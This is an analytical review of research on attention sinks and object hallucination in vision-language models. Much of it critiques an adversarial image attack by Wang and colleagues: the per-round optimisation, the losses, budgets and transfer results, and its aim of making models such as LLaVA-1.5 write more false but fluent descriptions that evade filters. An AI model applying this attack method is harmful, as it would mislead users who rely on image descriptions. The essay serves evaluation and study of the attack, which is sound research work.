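Wang and colleagues found that up to 73.5% of the sinks in LLaVA-1.5 were punctuation marks, articles and other tokens with little meaning. This agrees with *VASparse* (2025), where sinks were mostly text tokens such as full stops, even though image tokens far outnumbered text tokens. The percentage is less striking because such tokens are also common in ordinary prose. In "A man is sitting at a table with a bowl of cereal.", 8 of the 13 words and punctuation marks (62%) carry little meaning, if prepositions and "is" are included.

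The team averaged the middle-layer hidden states of all the image and prompt tokens and compared this average with each word of the answer. Sinks resembled the average much more than other words did. The team thinks this means a sink absorbs information from the whole input, and speculates that training on loosely related text makes the sink's summary of that input partial or wrong.

The resemblance may come simply from massive activations. Text sinks and many image sinks have them, and they can stand out even in an average over hundreds of tokens. If a full stop in the answer has large values in the same entries, its vector will resemble the average whatever information it has absorbed. Comparing the vectors again without those entries would show how much of the similarity remains.

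The summary hypothesis also fits poorly with the very small value vectors of most text and image sinks. A response sink would need a larger value vector to mislead later words through its content. With one that small, it could still draw attention away from the image, but it would pass on too little content to act as a bad summary.

### Few sinks, or scattered attention

Two later studies examined attention to the image itself, and their findings seem at first to conflict. In *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025) found that more image sinks were associated with fewer hallucinations. Sinks were dense in the first two layers of several VLMs and sparse in deeper layers. On 5,000 COCO photos, more of the 32 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B's second layer had dense sinks when the model wrote a correct word than when it wrote a hallucinated one.

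Their definition explains much of this. An image token is a sink if its average attention weight exceeds 0.0015, and a head is dense if at least 15% of the 576 image tokens (87) are sinks. If a head put all its attention on the image and spread it evenly, each token would get 0.0017. The threshold is therefore below an even share, whereas the study of ten VLMs in the previous section required 100 times an even share of the image's attention. A "dense sink head" is just a head that attends to a large part of the image, so its association with better descriptions is unsurprising. The result has little bearing on response sinks.

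Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, instead linked errors to scattered attention. LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention was concentrated on the computer when it correctly wrote "computer", but spread across the image when it wrote "potted plant" for a photo without one. Its attention heads also differed more in which parts of the image they attended to when its next-word prediction was less certain, and the share of hallucinated words rose with this difference.

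The two findings can both be true if broad attention helps in early layers and focused attention helps in later ones. Li and colleagues correct attention only in the middle and deep layers because they regard the early layers as mainly mixing image and text.

Their measure of scatter is entropy, which is higher the more evenly the attention is spread:

D = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

where aᵢ is the weight on image token i. As written, the formula uses the raw weights, which sum to the image's total share instead of 1, so D also depends on that total. If 576 tokens share 10% of the attention evenly, D is 0.87. If they share 20% just as evenly, D is 1.59. Higher entropy for hallucinated words could thus partly mean that they attend to the image *more*. The team's measure of disagreement between heads does rescale the weights first, so it avoids this problem.

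Li and colleagues' other result is closer to the original claim. In every model they checked, the image's share of attention fell as the answer grew longer, and hallucinated words clustered late in the answer, where that share was low. Errors were much more common among the 30% of words with the least attention to the image. But attention to the image and the error rate both change with position in the answer, so this correlation alone doesn't show that low attention causes the errors.

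### The same words at the same position

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of holding position constant. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 COCO photos and used CHAIR to label each object word as correct or hallucinated. For each word, they averaged the attention on its 20 most attended image patches over all heads in layers 5 to 18.

Taken together, correct words attended to the image more than hallucinated ones. But at most individual positions, hallucinated words attended to it as much as correct ones or more. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. An example with invented numbers shows how it happens:

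| Position in caption | Correct words | Their attention to the image | Hallucinated words | Their attention to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 800 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.22 |
| Late | 200 | 0.10 | 80 | 0.12 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.18 | 100 | 0.14 |

In both rows, attention to the image is 0.02 higher for hallucinated words than for correct words. The overall mean is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18 for correct words and 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.14 for hallucinated words. The mean is higher for correct words only because most of them appear early, when attention to the image is higher for all words.

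Zohrabi and colleagues found a second confounder. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object than when they mention it again, and they repeat correct objects more often than hallucinated ones. At any position, the correct words therefore include more repeats, which lowers their average attention to the image. Among first mentions at the same position, the gap between correct and hallucinated words largely disappeared. Overall, average attention to the image seems about the same for correct and hallucinated words.

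In the first ten layers, attention to the image fell quickly with position and differed little between true and false words. In the last ten, it stayed fairly stable and was sometimes higher for hallucinated words. Zohrabi and colleagues note that image sinks could explain high attention that brings little useful evidence. Removing the main image sinks leaves most answers unchanged, so a word can have a large share of its attention on the image and still take little information from it.

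Attention can still be useful as a warning sign. The team trained a small network to detect hallucinated words from the attention of each of the model's 1,024 heads, the model's confidence, and the word's position and repetition. Its AUC was 93.5%, against 82.8% without the attention data. When they balanced the test data so that position no longer predicted which words were hallucinated, a version of the detector still reached 88%. Individual heads thus seem to carry information that is lost in the average, though a head can predict an error without causing it.

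### Could position explain the drop after a sink?

The fall in CLIPScore after a sink has the same weakness as the pooled attention figures. Suppose the five sentences of a caption score 0.30, 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23. Splitting the caption after the first sentence gives a mean score of 0.30 before the split and 0.26 after it. Splitting it after the fourth gives 0.27 and 0.23. Every possible split gives a drop of 0.04 to 0.05, so the score would fall even after a sink placed at random.

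Showing that sinks matter would require a larger drop at a sink than at an ordinary full stop after the same number of sentences. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, because a change of subject might cause both the sink and a less relevant sentence, for example when the model finishes describing the main scene and moves on to the background.

A likely reason for errors late in a response is that models name the large, obvious objects first and then move on to things they can barely make out. Position doesn't cause errors by itself. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found that altering the image or the text context made hallucinations appear earlier. Something in the context therefore matters besides length, and response sinks could be part of it.

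*HaloProbe* shows that, at a given point in a caption, low average attention to the image does not distinguish false words from true ones. This makes a comparison that pools words from all positions poor evidence that sinks cause false descriptions, but it does not refute the claim. Sinks accumulate as a caption grows, so if they are what lowers attention to the image late in a caption, comparing words at the same position removes the effect being tested.

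### Interventions

A better test changes only the attention. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) did this by blocking attention to chosen parts of the input at chosen moments in four VLMs. Each model had to name the fruit in a photo and then solve an unrelated arithmetic puzzle.

Without blocking, all four models named the fruit correctly about 65% of the time. Blocking the image while the model wrote the fruit's name lowered this to between 15% and 37%. Blocking it during the preceding words ("The fruit in the image is") did not reduce accuracy. With the image blocked at the fruit's name, LLaVA-OneVision-7B often guessed apple or banana, and the smallest model took nouns from the puzzle and named "money" as the fruit. So the last step of the causal claim is sound, since a model that can't use the image when it writes the key word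 often writes something fluent and false.

The experiment also gives some support to the idea of summaries. Gupta and colleagues compared blocking the image only for the word in question with blocking it for every token after the image. Accuracy was 33% with the narrower block and 15% with the wider one in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and 47% and 29% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Other tokens must therefore have passed on some information about the fruit. But this indirect route helped these two models, and it did not help the two smaller models at all.

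Blocking the first token of the prompt throughout the answer slightly improved accuracy in the two models tested, partly because they answered the question more often. However, that token is a text sink. Blocking the models' entire earlier output was far too broad an intervention. It sent the models into loops such as "the fruit the fruit", and accuracy in LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell to 16%.

Other interventions change attention more broadly. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) reports that reducing attention to text lowers hallucination, and concludes that how attention is allocated is a cause. In its causal model, language habits affect the output only through attention. That is doubtful, because the feed-forward networks between the attention layers can also store associations, such as the one between roads and cars.

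In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) looked for individual heads whose attention to the image drops around hallucinated words. They kept 32 after checking how disabling candidates changed the probability of those words. On 400 new photos, their method lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 37% to 23%. It also lowered the share of real objects that the captions mentioned from 78% to 70%, and made the captions shorter. Shorter captions have fewer errors anyway, because errors come late. The improvement persisted when the team fixed the maximum length, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain it, but a more cautious style still might.

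Any test that lets the model write a new caption has this problem, because the words and their positions change along with the attention. Editing attention can also damage the text. When Zohrabi and colleagues tested one such method, the average length of the longest repeated passage in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions grew from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens.

*Focus Matters* (2026) keeps position and repetition constant through teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a caption it has already written and recalculating the probability of each word. Changing the values of tokens with low attention lowered the probability of hallucinated objects and had a much smaller effect on real ones.

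The same design would work for response sinks. An experimenter would take existing captions, block attention from later words to the sink, and compare the effect on hallucinated and correct first mentions at similar positions. As a control, the experimenter would block attention to an ordinary full stop nearby. If the sink causes false descriptions, blocking attention to it should make hallucinated words less probable without doing the same to correct ones, and the control should have a much smaller effect.

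The experimenter would also need to track where the freed attention goes. If it returned to the text sink, as it did when researchers disabled image sinks, hallucinated words might stay just as probable. That result would count against the idea that the sink acts as a harmful summary, but not against the idea that it draws attention away from the image. To separate the two ideas, the experimenter would need a second condition that moves the freed attention to the image tokens.

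The attack that Wang and colleagues built on their analysis is also an intervention, since it deliberately strengthens a response sink. But it does so by altering the photo, which also changes the image tokens. A rise in errors under attack is therefore not enough by itself to show that the sink caused the extra errors.

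## The attack that creates attention sinks

Wang and colleagues, from Fudan University and Alibaba, presented the breakfast-photo attack at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. The attack is based on their theory that hallucinated content tends to come after a response sink. If they are right, an image that makes the model produce stronger sinks should also make it write more false content.

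The attacker wants descriptions with more wrong objects, attributes and relations that still read as well as before, since clumsy text could alert users or trigger an automatic filter. It doesn't matter which errors the model makes. In *Attention Hijacking*, by contrast, a different team, also Wang and colleagues, chose the output in advance. One target answer was "No, there is nothing in the image", which anyone looking at the photo would know is wrong. An older attack delays the end marker, so the model keeps writing and makes more errors. The Fudan team objects that this attack produces answers eight times as long as normal, which makes them easy to detect.

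The attack's loss depends only on the model's hidden states and attention weights, which don't measure whether a sentence is true or fluent. The loss therefore includes neither of the attacker's two goals, which are to make the output false and to keep it fluent. The attack can succeed only if stronger sinks come with more errors and small changes to the pixels leave the grammar intact.

### One round of the attack

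The attacker starts from the original photo and repeats the same round 30 times. In each round, the model first writes a full answer about the current image. In the captioning experiments, the prompt was "Please describe this image in detail." The attacker then reads the hidden states and attention weights of all tokens at one layer, and averages the hidden states of the image and prompt tokens into one vector, h̄. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens for the image and the prompt is short, so most of this average comes from the image.

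The next step is to choose a token in the answer. For each answer token i, the attack computes the cosine similarity between its hidden state and the average:

sᵢ = cos(hᵢ, h̄)

The token with the highest similarity becomes the target for that round. For example, if the invented scores are 0.42 for "items", 0.38 for a full stop and 0.31 for "cereal", the target is "items". The team based this rule on their finding that natural sinks resemble the averaged input more than other words do. The rule doesn't measure how much attention the token receives.

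The attack then computes two losses for the target, adds them and moves every pixel value one step in the direction that lowers the total:

L = L_attn + α · L_emb

x ← x − γ · sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

α sets the weight of the second loss and γ is the step size. The attack then clips the image so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than the budget ε. As printed, the algorithm clips the pixel values to between −ε and ε, but that would wipe out the photo, so the limit must apply to the difference from the original. The next round begins with a new answer and a new choice of target.

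Wang and colleagues choose the target token again each round because an attacker can't know how long the victim's answer will be or which decoding rule will produce it. They want a perturbation that encourages sinks in general instead of at one fixed position. They also say they want as many sinks as possible, although each round strengthens only one token. They expect the choice to stabilize because sentence structure changes little between rounds.

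The gradient is valid only for the answer the model has just written. Selecting a word is a discrete choice with no gradient, so the attack can calculate how the pixels affect attention within that text but not how they affect which words the model chooses. The words change only as a side effect when the model describes the updated image, which is how all the new false content enters the description.

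### The attention loss

The first loss is meant to make later words attend to the target. The paper writes it only as CE(A′, idx), where CE stands for cross-entropy, idx is the target's position and A′ is the part of the attention map from the target's row to the end of the answer. The natural reading is that each row is a probability distribution over tokens, with the target as the "correct" token:

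L_attn = −(1/n) Σⱼ ln a(j, idx)

where a(j, idx) is the attention weight that token j gives the target and n is the number of rows.

Suppose three later tokens give the target 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 of their attention. The values of −ln for these weights are 3.00, 2.30 and 1.61, so the loss, which is their mean, is 2.30. After some rounds the weights might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The values would then be 0.69, 0.51 and 0.36, and the loss would be 0.52. The loss would be zero only if every later token put all its attention on the target.

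Read this way, the loss is closely related to *OPERA*'s score for detecting response sinks, which multiplies the weights a token receives. In the example, 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 is 0.001, and −ln(0.001)/3 is again 2.30, so lowering the loss raises the product. The similarity would make sense, since the attack's code is based on *OPERA*'s. But Wang and colleagues release their code only on request, so outsiders can't easily check the formula.

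The exact formula for the loss could matter because standard cross-entropy functions apply a softmax to their input first. If the team passed attention weights to such a function, the loss in the example would fall only from 6.44 to 5.95 (with 700 tokens in the sequence), and it would depend almost entirely on the average weight. If the loss instead takes the logarithm of the weights directly, a small increase to a weight of 0.05 lowers it four times as much as the same increase to a weight of 0.20, so the attack would focus on the tokens that attend least to the target.

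The paper also doesn't explain how it combines the attention heads in a layer. If one of LLaVA-1.5's 32 heads gives the target a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0.05, the average is 0.08 but the maximum is 0.9. An attack based on the maximum could stop after creating a sink in one head, while one based on the average would have to create sinks in many heads.

Under any of these readings, the loss doesn't determine which tokens lose attention. If a word's attention weight on the target rises from 0.05 to 0.5, its weights on other tokens must fall by a total of 0.45. In the attackers' theory, the image tokens lose this attention and the description drifts away from the photo. But in many VLMs, a text sink near the start of the prompt receives about half of the attention or more. If most of the 0.45 comes from that sink, the attack can create a strong response sink while the image keeps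 nearly all its attention.

### The embedding loss and its cap

The second loss pulls the target's hidden state towards the averaged input:

L_emb = max(0, σ − s_idx)

where s_idx is the target's similarity to the average and σ is a threshold. With σ = 0.6 (also invented), a target with a similarity of 0.42 has a loss of 0.18. At a similarity of 0.6 or more the loss is zero, and so is its gradient, which leaves only the attention loss to guide the update.

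The cap comes from the theory that a sink misleads the model because it holds only part of the information in the input. On that view, a token that matched the whole input too closely could summarize it well and might even help the model. Wang and colleagues therefore raise the similarity only to a level based on the sinks they observed in each model. They don't report the values of σ.

The cap probably doesn't work as intended. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two vectors, so two tokens with a similarity of 0.6 to the average can contain quite different information, and either one could be incomplete or wrong. The average is also a poor stand-in for the content of a photo, because it would be the same if the 576 vectors were in a different order.

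Another difficulty is that both vectors in the similarity depend on the pixels. The attack can raise the similarity by moving the target's hidden state towards the average, or by moving the average towards the target. The published algorithm does not hold the average fixed. Moving the average may well be easier, because the pixels determine the image tokens directly and affect the answer's tokens only through attention. It would also corrupt the image tokens, which could cause false descriptions even without a sink.

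### Settings

The team computed attacks on four open models: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. They set α to 1 and tried budgets of 2/255, 5/255 and 8/255. The formula for the budget does not specify the p-norm, but the attack clips each pixel value separately, which implies the usual p = ∞.

The paper describes the hidden states and attention weights as coming from a middle layer, but the appendix lists the second-to-last layer for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP and the third-to-last for the other two models. LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model has 32 layers, so the attack strengthens the sink in layer 31. Attention there can affect the next word only through that layer and the last one, and the 30 earlier layers have already had many chances to use the image. The gradient passes back through those layers to reach the pixels, so the attack also changes what they compute. But the loss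 measures only what happens near the end, and a sink in layer 31 could be a by-product of damage done much earlier.

The appendix gives the step size as 5, without a unit. If this means 5/255, each step is larger than the smallest budget, 2/255. With that budget, a step could lower a red value from 120 to 115, and clipping would then raise it to 118. If the gradient later changed sign, the value would jump to 122. It could never settle between 118 and 122. With a budget of 8/255, it could also take some values between its limits of 112 and 128, such as 115 or 117. Smaller steps might therefore produce stronger attacks at the smallest budget than the ones the team tested.

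### The breakfast photo, step by step

The paper shows four stages of the attack on LLaVA-1.5. A sink can't influence the words before it, so the last column shows whether the sink could have caused the error.

| Step | Sink | False content | Position of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "items" | A cup of cereal among the food | After the sink |
| 3 | "is" | The man is holding a spoon | After the sink, if it is the "is" in this phrase |
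| 10 | "hand" | The man is holding a bowl in his hand | Before the sink, which ends the phrase |
| 18 | A punctuation mark | A woman instead of a man | Before the sink |

Only the first stage clearly fits the theory, and its error has little to do with the attack. In each round, the model answers before the image is changed, so its first answer describes either the clean photo or one that has been updated once, depending on how the team numbered the steps.

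The most striking error, "woman", is the fifth word of the description at step 18. The sink at that stage is a full stop according to the figure and a comma according to the text, but the description has no punctuation before "woman". The words before it, "The image features a", are the same as at step 1, so the change must have come from the altered image tokens and not from the sink. The sink could have influenced only later claims, such as the one that she is holding a box of cereal.

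The team also gave the finished image to InstructBLIP, which has a different visual encoder. It again described a man, though it added several chairs, with three along each wall. The change from man to woman seems specific to LLaVA-1.5.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the sink moved from a word with a concrete meaning to a punctuation mark. This makes it look more like natural response sinks, which are typically punctuation marks or, as *SAGE* also found, short conjunctions such as "and". *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) offers a reason why punctuation suits this role. The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies a fixed transformation to it, which pushes its hidden state in a direction that triggers massive activations. Full stops and line breaks behave similarly because, in several heads, they attend almost entirely to themselves.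 A word like "items" usually attends more to its context, so it may be harder to turn into a strong sink.

However, according to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), LLaMA-2-7B has massive activations only on the first token of the sequence and on the first full stop or line break. LLaVA-1.5-7B is derived from that model, and the prompt in the captioning experiments already ends with a full stop, so a full stop in the *answer* would not normally have massive activations. Comparing the full stop at step 18 in the clean and attacked runs would show whether the attack had given it massive activations, but the attack paper doesn't report this.

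### Separating the two losses

Wang and colleagues say they chose α = 1 after an ablation study, but they don't show its results or report an attack that uses only one of the losses. Their only control is random noise of the same size as the perturbation, which can show that optimising the image matters but not that the sinks do. Optimising the image to scramble its tokens, without considering attention, might work just as well.

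Even with α = 1, the two losses can have unequal influence, because the update depends only on the sign of the combined gradient at each pixel. If the attention loss contributes +0.003 and the embedding loss −0.001, the sum is +0.002, and the pixel moves as it would with the attention loss alone. If one gradient is larger at nearly every pixel, the other loss has almost no effect. The paper doesn't report gradient sizes.

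The embedding loss might even create sinks by itself. In LLaMA-2-7B, Sun and colleagues measured a largest entry of about 2,600 and a median of 0.2. Averaged over roughly 620 input tokens, that single value still adds about 4 to its entry of h̄, 20 times the size of a typical entry in a single token. Pulling a token towards h̄ may therefore pull it towards the text sink at the start of the prompt. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that the hidden states of later sinks in a speech-recognition model point in nearly the same direction as the first token's. Rotating them away from that direction removed both the sinks and their massive activations.

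A token that came to resemble the average in this way would gain hardly any information about the photo. Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B with their average values from other texts, and mean accuracy on five benchmarks stayed at 69%. Setting them to zero cut accuracy to 37%. The model needs these values, but they are practically the same for every input.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the attack. The massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B stay nearly constant up to layer 30 and then fade, so they may contribute less to the average at the layer where the attack reads it. Tokens can also be sinks without massive activations. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) found that a substantial share of the image tokens that attract attention at every step have no unusually large entries. In one example, two of five such tokens lacked the massive values that the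 other three had in entries 1415 and 2533. So the attack could strengthen a response sink through the attention loss alone, without making that sink's hidden state resemble the text sink's.

A factorial experiment would help separate these possibilities by running the attack with both losses, with each one alone and with neither, and measuring both the errors and the attention on the target. Wang and colleagues show the attack's effect on attention only in a map for a single example. An additional control could apply the attention loss to a randomly chosen ordinary word. If that caused as many false statements, resemblance to the averaged input would not matter.

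Even then, the two losses may be impossible to separate by changing pixels alone. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) ran a factorial test on text-only models, in which misspelled fragments of a question attracted excessive attention. It concluded that this attention can't be manipulated on its own. Suppressing the sinks created by the misspellings also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, by up to 0.31. An attack guided only by the attention loss would have a similar problem, because it would still alter the image tokens.

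The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the attack much as its creators do, saying that it induces additional sinks to amplify bias from the training data and trigger hallucinations. The creators' own results suggest that sinks can't be the whole explanation. They tried a defence that stops the answer before a sink appears, so that no word in it can depend on the sink. With this defence, the share of hallucinated words in InstructBLIP's answers still rose from 53% for clean images to 70% for attacked ones at the largest budget. The attack must therefore cause at least some hallucinations in another way, as it did with "woman" in the breakfast photo.

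An experimenter could test how much of the rest depends on the sink by keeping the finished adversarial image and blocking attention to the response sink, as in the test proposed for ordinary captions. This would leave the image tokens unchanged.

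## How much the sink attack changes what models say

Wang and colleagues picked the breakfast photo as a single example. In their tests on undefended models whose weights the attacker had, the attack raised the share of sentences with false content by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The effect is probably real, but weaknesses in the tests make its exact size uncertain, and changing the decoding rule can make a bigger difference on clean photos.

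### The tests

Wang and colleagues attacked four open models from 2023. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use the EVA visual encoder, while LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra use CLIP. The team also tried finished images on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small commercial models from 2024.

The photos for the description task came from HalluBench. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set of 200 Visual Genome photos and added hand-written facts to the existing annotations. The main score is the share of sentences that GPT-4 judges to be hallucinated. Wang and colleagues do not state how many of the 200 photos they used.

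They also report a share of hallucinated words, but it adds little information. GPT-4 gives one verdict per sentence, and every word in a rejected sentence appears to count as hallucinated. InstructBLIP's descriptions of clean photos, for example, had 17.0 hallucinated words per hallucinated sentence, and their average sentence had 16.7 words. A long sentence with one wrong noun would therefore add more to this score than a short sentence that is entirely false.

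The second task used OK-VQA, a set of questions about photos that require some outside knowledge.

### Results with full access to the model

The table gives the percentage of hallucinated sentences for clean photos, followed by the highest percentage under attack at any of the three perturbation budgets.

| Model | Beam search | Greedy search | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.91 → 68.41 | 68.05 → 71.72 | 49.39 → 56.31 |
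| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.62 → 65.07 | 45.17 → 53.04 | 48.03 → 55.67 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.13 → 64.59 | 54.42 → 59.37 | 54.00 → 61.27 |
| Shikra | 52.95 → 57.88 | 45.70 → 56.02 | 48.24 → 56.98 |

The rate rose in all 36 combinations of four models, three decoding rules and three budgets. The average rise was 3.0 points at the smallest budget, 4.2 at the middle one and 6.2 at the largest. At the largest budget, that is about one extra false sentence for every four photos.

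In one published example, InstructBLIP described a clean photo of a dog leaping for a frisbee as set in a swimming pool surrounded by chairs and benches. It described the attacked photo as set in a stadium with a large audience. In another example, the attack led LLaVA-1.5 to add a person at the foot of a clock tower, whom it described as perhaps taking a photo. In both cases the model still named the main subject, and the new errors were in the surroundings.

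Hallucination rates are already so high for clean photos that the totals under attack can make the attack seem more effective than it is. Wang and colleagues highlight that up to 75.74% of the words in a description were hallucinated, measured on LLaVA-1.5 with beam search at the middle budget. Without the attack, the rate was 71.68%, and at the smallest budget the attack lowered it to 68.17%.

The choice of decoding rule often mattered more than the attack. On clean photos, 45% of LLaVA-1.5's sentences were hallucinated with greedy search and 60% with beam search. This gap is larger than any rise in the table. Even on attacked photos, greedy search produced a lower share of hallucinated sentences (53%) than beam search did on clean ones.

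Sentence length may explain part of the gap. On clean photos, LLaVA-1.5's sentences averaged 25 words with beam search and 18 with greedy search, and a longer sentence has more chances to include an error. But length doesn't explain the attack's effect, because the greedy sentences stayed at about 18 words under the strongest attack while the hallucination rate rose by almost eight points.

### Comparison with random noise

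As a control, Wang and colleagues added random noise instead of the optimised perturbation. The table shows the change in the share of hallucinated sentences, in percentage points, averaged across the four models and three decoding rules.

| Budget | Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| 5/255 | +4.2 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | +6.2 | −1.4 |

Noise raised the rate in only 15 of the 36 combinations, and more noise did not produce more errors. This is the best evidence that optimising the image matters.

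The individual results are less clear. With beam search at 2/255, noise raised MiniGPT-4's rate by 5.22 points and the attack raised it by 3.29. Noise also had the larger effect in two other beam-search comparisons, though by less than a tenth of a point.

The noise results also give a rough idea of the measurement error. They range from −5.0 to +5.2 points, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If each test used all 200 photos, or around 900 sentences, chance alone would produce differences between two tests with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. This estimate treats the sentences as independent, which is a simplification. A rise of two or three points in one model could therefore easily be chance.

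A rise in all 36 combinations is much harder to explain by chance. But the combinations aren't independent, because they presumably use the same photos and because each clean score is the baseline for three budgets. One unusually low clean score would make all three attacks on that model look stronger.

The paper's presentation also favours the attack. For each model and decoding rule, it compares the best attack result across the three budgets with the noise result at each budget, and the highest of three uncertain numbers tends to be too high. If we also take the best of the three noise results, the attack still produces the larger rise in all 12 cases, averaging 6.6 points compared with 1.1 for noise. The closest case is MiniGPT-4 with beam search, at 6.46 for the attack and 5.22 for noise.

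The noise may also have been weaker than the attack. Wang and colleagues say that they used Gaussian noise of the same magnitude, but they don't explain how they matched the magnitudes. If they only applied the same limit to each pixel's change, most of the noise values could have been well below that limit, whereas the attack's large steps push many pixels to it. A stricter control would shuffle the attack's changes among the pixels, which would keep the size of every change but destroy the pattern.

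### What the judge counts as false

Gaps in the annotations can mislead GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues give an example from the training data they built, where GPT-4 had no added facts. For a photo of skiers, GPT-4 rejected a sentence about a blue sky with clouds because no annotation mentioned the sky. It accepted that people were skiing down a snowy slope, then rejected a later sentence partly because no annotation mentioned snow on the slope.

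Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts by hand on about 250 sentences describing 20 photos. The added facts raised its accuracy from 88.30% to 95.84%.

That accuracy may not carry over to the attack experiments, because Wang and colleagues used a different prompt. It tells the judge to watch for claims that go beyond the annotations, which probably makes the judge stricter. The prompt that Zhao and colleagues published lacks this instruction. Zhao and colleagues measured a rate of 36.7% for unattacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with beam search, far below the 59.62% in the attack paper. The two teams also used different beam widths, so the prompt may not be the only reason for the gap, but the comparison shows that absolute rates mean little outside one set of experiments.

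A strict judge would not matter much if it made the same mistakes on clean and attacked photos. It could inflate the attack's effect, though, if attacked models more often mention minor details that are true but missing from the annotations. The human labels are useful here. Two experts marked the hallucinations in four sets of responses, all from greedy search, and the team averaged their results:

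| Model | Judge | Clean | Attacked (8/255) | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Humans | 49.32% | 52.10% | 2.78 |
| MiniGPT-4 | GPT-4 | 54.42% | 57.38% | 2.96 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Humans | 42.44% | 47.58% | 5.14 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4 | 45.17% | 53.04% | 7.87 |

The human experts found a rise in both models, so the effect isn't just an artefact of GPT-4's judgments. For LLaVA-1.5, however, the rise they found was only about two thirds as large as the rise measured with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the experts knew which responses came from attacked photos. If they did, they may have looked harder for errors in those responses.

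They also don't report whether GPT-4 gives the same verdicts when it judges the same text twice. *Evaluating the Quality of Hallucination Benchmarks for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) treats this consistency, called test-retest reliability, as a requirement and uses it to select benchmark questions. Judging the clean descriptions a second time would show how much of the 2.2-point spread comes from the judge.

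### Transfer to other models

The attack also worked on models other than the one used to compute it. Each of the four open models served as the surrogate for the other three, which gives 36 results across the three decoding rules. The share of hallucinated sentences rose in 35 of them and fell by 0.2 points in the other.

The attack transferred most strongly from LLaVA-1.5 to Shikra. With beam search, it raised Shikra's rate by 10.90 points, from 52.95% to 63.85%, although the same images raised LLaVA-1.5's rate by only 2.74 points. The result holds across decoding methods, since Shikra's rate also rose by 10.68 points with greedy search and 9.58 with nucleus sampling.

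Across all the transfer results, the average rise was 6.8 points when the surrogate and target had the same type of visual encoder and 3.0 points when they did not. The same images caused an average rise of 6.3 points on the surrogates themselves. So an attacker who has a model with the same type of encoder as the target seems to do just as well without the target's weights.

The attack images work just as well on a different language model behind a similar encoder, which is evidence against the idea that the attack depends on a sink tailored to one language model. A simpler explanation is that the perturbation corrupts the encoder's output, and any language model that receives it makes more errors. The transfer results can't rule out that the corrupted output might also cause response sinks in both models. Measuring attention in the target model would help test this.

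Wang and colleagues report that the share of hallucinated words rose by 3.40 points in one commercial model and 5.32 in the other. These rises are hard to interpret because the noise comparison covers only the open models, and random noise alone once raised this share by 5.29 points in one of them, InstructBLIP. Human experts who sorted the errors found that the open models more often made things up, while the commercial ones more often got an attribute or a relation wrong.

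### Answers to questions

On OK-VQA, the attack lowered accuracy most in transfer, when images computed on MiniGPT-4 reduced InstructBLIP's accuracy by 9.00 points, from 56.33% to 47.33%. When the attacker had the target model's weights, the largest drop was 7.67 points, for LLaVA-1.5 (from 60.00% to 52.33%).

Each question has answers from five people. A model's answer gets full marks if it exactly matches at least three of theirs, two thirds of a mark if it matches two, and one third if it matches one. Wang and colleagues say only that they used a subset of the questions, but it probably contained 100. Apart from rounding, all 52 accuracies in their results are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which is how much a third of a mark on one question would change the average over 100 questions.

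With 100 questions, a loss of nine points means nine more wrong answers. If an altered photo changed 20 answers, each equally likely to get better or worse, the net change would typically be four or five points in either direction. A loss of nine is about twice that, but it's also the largest of 48 results, so it probably overstates the effect.

Accuracy fell in 40 of the 48 comparisons, by an average of 1.2 points at the smallest budget, 3.1 at the middle one and 3.9 at the largest. It rose in the other eight. The team suggests that limitations in the human answers may explain these increases, but it scored the clean photos against the same answers. Sampling error seems more likely. This task has no noise control either.

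The drop in accuracy is also hard to explain with response sinks. To score well, a model must match a human answer exactly, so it has to reply in a word or two, which leaves almost no later words for a response sink to influence.

### Fluency and confidence

The attack left the text as readable as before. GPT-4's fluency scores stayed high for both white-box and transferred images, and so did the text's predictability under GPT-2. The descriptions also stayed about the same length. With beam search, InstructBLIP averaged 4.5 sentences for clean photos and between 4.4 and 4.6 for attacked ones. A filter that checks for broken grammar or unusually long replies would therefore be unlikely to detect the attack.

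Wang and colleagues did not report the probabilities that the attacked VLM gave its own words, or ask it how sure it was, so their results don't show that the attack makes models state falsehoods confidently.

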